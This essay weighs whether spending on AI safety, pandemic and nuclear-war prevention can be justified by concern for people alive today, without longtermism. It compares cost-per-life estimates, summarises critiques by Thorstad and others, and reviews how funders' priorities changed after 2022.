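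Later research has moved on to other questions. Moss (2025), in *Framing EA*, tested slogans for effective altruism and found that those containing "doing good better", the title of MacAskill's first book, did worse. His team then planned to compare messages about AI with general messages about effective altruism. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports tests of AI messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. A campaigner who gave up longtermism only because the public preferred other messages would have the same reason to stop talking about extinction.

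## Whether concern for people alive today supports the same work

An organisation can stop talking about future generations, start warning that AI may kill people alive today, and keep funding the same projects. Little is lost if concern for people alive today is strong enough to justify those projects, which depends mostly on how much risk a given sum of money removes.

### A billion dollars, with and without future people

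Suppose, for illustration, that $1 billion lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates that the four charities it recommends save a life for between $3,500 and $5,500. On these figures, a donor who cares only about people alive today should fund the work on extinction.

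Now suppose the same $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by only 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million. Counting only people alive today, each life saved then costs $125,000, and the donor should buy malaria nets instead. A longtermist who expects 100 trillion future people would still fund work to prevent extinction, at about $10 a life.

If saving a life costs $4,500, spending $1 billion on safety breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 0.003 percentage points. If it lowers the risk by less, the donor has to count future people to justify the spending. If the reduction is only one in a million, she has to count about 220 billion people, or roughly everyone who will live in the next 2,200 years if ten billion are born each century.

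Neel Nanda's thresholds of 1% for AI and 0.1% for pandemics measure the size of each risk, not how much of it money can remove, so they don't settle which case is the real one. Lifland (2022) tried to estimate what money can do in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. For AI, he started from an old guess by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk. He assumed that the spending would last 30 years and the total risk was 10%, so $3 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, at a cost of $375 per life saved. His other estimates were $450 for campaigns to improve the lives of farm animals (converted into human lives), $1,000 for preventing pandemics, $1,250 for preventing nuclear war and $4,500 for GiveWell's charities.

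Lifland thought any of these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten or even 100, so he treated them as roughly equal. For pandemics, for example, he started with a published estimate that implied about $104,000 per life, then divided it by 100 because its source had called it conservative. He also gave a range of $125 to $1,250 per life for work on existential risk in general. A reader pointed out that this range came from a proposal about what funders *should* be willing to pay, which doesn't show that any existing work saves lives at that cost. The top of the range corresponds to reducing risk by 0.01 percentage points per $1 billion, the same as in the hopeful version of the example above.

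Other readers thought the estimates flattered existential risk. One expected the first $1 billion to buy much more safety than later billions, and guessed that a donor arriving after the cheap opportunities had gone might get 10 to 100 times less for her money. Another noted that people alive today grow old and die. If an engineered pandemic strikes in 2090, most of its victims will have been born after 2022, and someone who counts only the present generation must leave them out. (The second objection matters less for AI if it arrives within ten years.)

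Some of the sceptics decided where Open Philanthropy's money went. Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants for Open Philanthropy, wrote on Twitter that AI risk was hard enough to reduce that donors might need to value future people for the work "to beat bednets". Alexander Berger had similar doubts about how much the work could achieve. Dustin Moskovitz remarked that an advantage of 4 to 20 times over health charities, without counting future people, did not look like a "slam dunk". Berger later justified the name "Global Catastrophic Risks" by saying that AI and pandemics were not only long-term issues. He could say so sincerely while still doubting that the deaths of people now alive were enough to justify every grant, so his reason for the new name may not have been the reason for the spending.

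If farm animals matter even moderately, chicken campaigns match AI safety on Lifland's figures, and human extinction would also end factory farming. But a chicken raised for meat may live only 40 days, so a campaign started today helps birds that have not hatched. A donor who counted only creatures alive now would have to exclude those birds along with future people. Hardly anyone holds that view, and most people who reject longtermism presumably care about the next few generations as well as their own.

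### What a government could justify

A government normally asks whether a policy is worth more to its citizens than it costs, not whether it does more good than the best charity in the world. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that much more spending to prevent catastrophes would pass this test even if future generations did not matter at all. Their calculation for the United States has four steps.

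1. The risk. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people, or 1.85% per decade. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
2. The cost. A decade of new vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for unknown germs, arms control and AI safety research would cost less than $400 billion.
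3. The effect. They expect this to lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. The value. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for a life saved is $7 million, which makes the lives worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Under less cautious assumptions (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the plan is worth more than 20 times its cost.

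The third step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to agree that the plan would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the plan did so in only one in 2,000, the cautious version of the calculation would fail. The case for the measures against pandemics is stronger because it doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

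But the plan would be poor value for a donor who can give anywhere. If it lowers risk by 0.1 percentage points, it costs about $2.2 million for each American life saved. Counting lives worldwide brings that down to $80,000, or to $16,000 with a more hopeful reduction of 0.5 points. Even $16,000 is several times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life. Lifland raised the same objection to an earlier version of Shulman's argument. The AI part of the plan might do better than the average, since it accounts for at most $10 billion of the budget. It would match GiveWell's charities if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.03 points.

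Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds a case for spending much more on AI alone. Standard valuations put the worth of avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, a country might reasonably spend 5% of its output every year to remove it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios in his model, spending at least 1% of output a year is justified without placing any value on later generations. For the United States that is about $300 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley's plan gives AI at most $1 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley were costing research they could already name, while Jones was estimating how much it would be worth spending on safety if money could buy it.

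Shulman and Thornley also describe how spending would differ under strong longtermism. Money would go to refuges, shelters where a small group could survive a disaster and later rebuild civilisation, even though these would save few of the people now alive. It would also go to protection against AI and pandemics that costs too much to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Some money would move away from preventing nuclear war, which Ord thinks has a 5% chance of happening this century but only a 0.1% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

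They think these differences would have little effect on existential risk, partly because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and partly because safeguards overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes and a 10% chance that an escaped germ destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. If safer laboratories halve the chance of escape, they remove 0.5 percentage points of risk. If better monitoring has already halved the chance that an escaped germ destroys civilisation, the same laboratories remove only 0.25 points. A government that has bought all the good safeguards therefore gets less and less from the expensive ones.

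Governments could still build refuges, because they can count what citizens are willing to pay for their moral beliefs. If each American would pay $5 a year for the sake of distant generations, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley consider enough. They want longtermists to argue for their view in public to raise that figure, and otherwise to commit to the ordinary cost-benefit test. Voters would throw out a government that cut pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in existential risk, and they might reasonably distrust longtermists who seemed to be waiting for a chance to make such cuts.

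### Where the two arguments come apart

People who already accept longtermism see the comparison differently. Most of Barnes's objections to the new wording in November 2023 were about longtermist work that the new reason does not cover.

His first example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, compares a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. For people alive today, the second is about 1% worse, but a longtermist thinks it is enormously worse if the survivors of the first would recover. The term "global catastrophic risk" covers both wars, which obscures this difference.

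That "as long as" is disputed. The commenter titotal thought that diseases that kill half of humanity were vastly more likely than ones that kill everybody, including people in bunkers and in Antarctica. Another commenter, Pablo, answered that a few thousand survivors would stay vulnerable to other threats for a long time, so a disaster could ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept the longtermist's ethics but challenge the population forecasts that longtermists rely on. The Forum summary *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* explains that Parfit's contrast holds only if the population returns to its old path after anything short of extinction. If it doesn't, a plague that kills half of humanity could leave every later generation half as large, and preventing it would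 also benefit the distant future. The contrast also holds only if saving lives is the cheapest way to raise the long-run population, and permanently expanding the supply of natural resources might be cheaper.

Whether a funder argues from longtermism or from concern for people alive today can also change how AI ranks against pandemics. In the Twitter discussion of Lifland's post, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked why the danger that AI might "kill all of us" wasn't a powerful enough reason by itself. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered that the worst engineered pandemic would probably leave about one person in 10,000 alive to rebuild, while AI would kill everyone. Longtermism is therefore a reason to prefer AI safety to biosecurity, and a funder who gives it up should move some money from AI safety to biosecurity.

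Barnes's second objection was about trajectory change. Suppose humanity survives but achieves only 1% of the good it could have done. Preventing extinction has gained that 1%, and improving the outcome could gain up to 99 times as much. People who want only to prevent catastrophes have no reason to pursue that further gain. The figure of 99 doesn't account for the odds of success, which may be very poor, but it explains why longtermists want somebody to look for ways to improve the outcome.

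He also worried that the future might contain more suffering than happiness, for example if factory farming continues indefinitely. Preventing extinction could then do harm from a longtermist point of view, while concern for people alive today would still favor it. Vasco Grilo replied in January 2026 that this problem applies just as much to longtermists who work on preventing extinction. He is right that the problem already existed when the work was called longtermist, but people who drop that name may also stop asking whether the future will contain more suffering than happiness.

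Barnes's last examples were kinds of work whose benefits come late, such as reforming institutions, researching which problems matter most, and patient philanthropy (investing money now so that people can spend a larger sum in the distant future). These do little for people who expect AI to kill them by 2035.

The replies defended the argument from the present generation, which Barnes had also doubted. Vanessa Kosoy thought that someone who gave longtermism almost no credence should still prefer AI safety to global health. She added that the case does not require caring about everyone equally, since a disaster that kills most people will kill most of whichever group one cares about. Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project (not the David Moss who runs the movement's surveys) said that his organisation's rough calculations supported the same conclusion even over ten years. He thought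 people see global health as the best buy in the short run because GiveWell looks for charities with strong evidence, and that many other options look competitive without the demand for certainty. He acknowledged that the calculations had very wide margins of error and did not yet include a comparison with animal welfare.

The same large funder still seems to value the certainty. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving increases its yearly support for these charities, whereas a donor convinced by Moss's calculations might have moved the money to preventing catastrophes.

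Ryan Greenblatt had a more radical reply to Barnes. He argued that if AI goes well, people alive today might become immortal and far more intelligent, with lives more than 1,000 times better than now. Surviving until then would be worth so much to them that reducing the risk from AI would easily do more good than handing out malaria nets. He acknowledged that the same argument might also justify developing AI faster, or preserving the dead very cheaply in the hope of reviving them.

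Rough arithmetic shows how far this could separate the two groups. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If a safe superintelligence could have saved them all, then delaying it by a year would be as bad for people alive today as a 0.75-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. Someone who counts only those people should reject a one-year pause that lowers the risk by 0.1 points, while a longtermist who expects 100 trillion future people should accept it if it lowers the risk by even 0.0001 points. MacAskill warned in 2022 that people recruited without longtermism might push for faster AI, and on these assumptions their reasoning would be correct. The assumptions are extreme, though, and someone who doubts that AI will cure death has much less reason to hurry.

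### Whether longtermists overrate their own argument

The longtermist case so far has assumed 100 trillion future people. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* gives a typical low estimate 100 times larger, and puts only about a millionth of one percent of the value an existential catastrophe would destroy in the next 100 years. David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at the same Oxford institute as Greaves, thinks numbers like these come from mistakes in calculation. His *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that more happy people make the world better, and still finds the value of preventing extinction inflated by many orders of magnitude.

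The first mistake is to treat a risk that returns every century as if removing it once were enough. Nick Bostrom calculated that, if humanity could otherwise last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. But to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. The reduction needed is therefore far larger than Bostrom's figure suggests, and most of it would have to happen long after everyone now alive has died.

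The second mistake is to ignore the other dangers. A person or civilisation saved from a pandemic in 2050 may still die in a nuclear war in 2070. Thorstad reworked a well-known estimate of the cost per year of life saved by spending $250 billion on biosecurity. The most favourable version gave between 13 cents and $5. Once he added a total risk of 20% per century, that rose to between $50 and $200, and less favourable versions rose to thousands or hundreds of thousands of dollars. GiveWell's charities save a year of life for about $100. With a total risk of 1% per century the figures hardly changed, so the correction matters mainly to people who think the total risk is high.

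The third mistake is to assume that humanity will grow as large as its environment can support. Ordinary demographic models give a significant chance that the population will eventually fall well below one billion, which would leave far fewer future people to save.

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, a humanity that survives this one can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one. At ten billion people a century, that is 50 billion people. Spending the $1 billion in the example to lower the present risk by one in a million would then save 50,000 lives at $20,000 each. Malaria nets save lives for less, so a longtermist should also prefer them. Counting future people multiplies the value of the money by about six, whereas the estimate of 100 trillion people multiplied it by 12,500.

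Thorstad concludes in *High risk, low reward* that high estimates of risk generally lower the value of reducing it. For people alive today, the opposite is closer to the truth, because the same effort can usually remove more risk when the danger is larger. So someone who becomes much more worried about AI, and expects later centuries to be just as dangerous, has good reason to rely less on longtermism, regardless of what has happened to its reputation.

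Longtermists can answer this objection if the danger is temporary. If humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk drops to almost nothing and stays there, then surviving this century secures a very long future. Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for such a drop. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall 2024) disputes his treatment of one possible cause, humanity's spread beyond the Earth. A trustworthy AI might also lower the risk by protecting people from later dangers. AI safety would then differ from work on other risks, because solving it would also remove much of the background risk, but this assumes a great deal about an AI that nobody has built.

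### Which work lost its argument, and which lost its money

The table sorts the main kinds of work by how strong the case for each is if only people alive today, and perhaps their children, count. The last column shows what happened to the funding for each after 2022.

| Work | Case without distant generations | Money after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under control, testing models, AI policy | Good, if $1 billion removes more than about 0.003 points of risk | Grew |
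| Preventing pandemics | Good, since smaller pandemics count too | Continued |
| Preventing nuclear war | Better than under longtermism | Grew at the Emerging Challenges Fund, from a low level |
| Welfare of digital minds | Depends on whether AI systems can suffer soon | Good Ventures withdrew in 2024 and reopened the subject in 2025 |
| Refuges | Weak | Unclear |
| Research on which problems matter most | Weak | Open Philanthropy went on paying, but two Oxford institutes closed |
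| Improving long-run values, governing outer space | Weak | Lost the FTX Future Fund |
| Preventing astronomical suffering in the far future | Weak | The Center on Long-Term Risk kept going |
| Patient philanthropy | Very weak | A dedicated fund was still operating in 2025 |

Some of the work in the lower rows lost funding, as we would expect if funders had stopped believing in longtermism, but that was seldom the reason. Work on values and on outer space lost the Future Fund's small grants because of the fraud at FTX. Good Ventures stopped funding work on digital minds, but it also stopped funding work on shrimp and wild animals, which need help now.

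The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford is the best test, because so much of its research was useful only to people who take the distant future seriously. Its papers discuss infinite populations, tiny probabilities of enormous value and whether humanity's survival is a good thing. It also employed Thornley and Thorstad, so the donors who funded longtermism's philosophers also funded some of their best critics. Open Philanthropy gave the institute about $2.5 million in early 2023 and later added two grants totaling $3.1 million. Its website lists all of this funding under "global catastrophic risks", a heading that did not exist when it made the first grant.

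The institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its published history gives no reason, so the closure can't be taken as a funder's judgment on longtermism. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and his colleagues developed many of the field's ideas, had closed on 16 April 2024. It said Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. Longtermist philosophy had lost two of its main academic centres within 16 months.

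Founders Pledge's *PPF Impact Report 2025* (2025) shows that its Patient Philanthropy Fund was still running, which suggests that short AI timelines had not persuaded everyone. If they had, patient philanthropy should have ended first, since money saved for the next century is useless to people who won't live to see it. The clearest narrowing of focus came in 2026, when EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with one for transformative AI, though its managers gave practical reasons and did not reject the old fund's philosophy.

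Nuclear war deserves more money if the present generation is what counts than it does under longtermism, so spending on it is another test of whether funders changed their reasons. The Emerging Challenges Fund did give more to nuclear work after changing its name. Open Philanthropy, with hundreds of times as much to spend, had no nuclear programme even after renaming its portfolio. Good grants may have been hard to find, because experts disagree about what would make nuclear war less likely, but a funder that had really changed its reasons would have had a strong motive to look for them.
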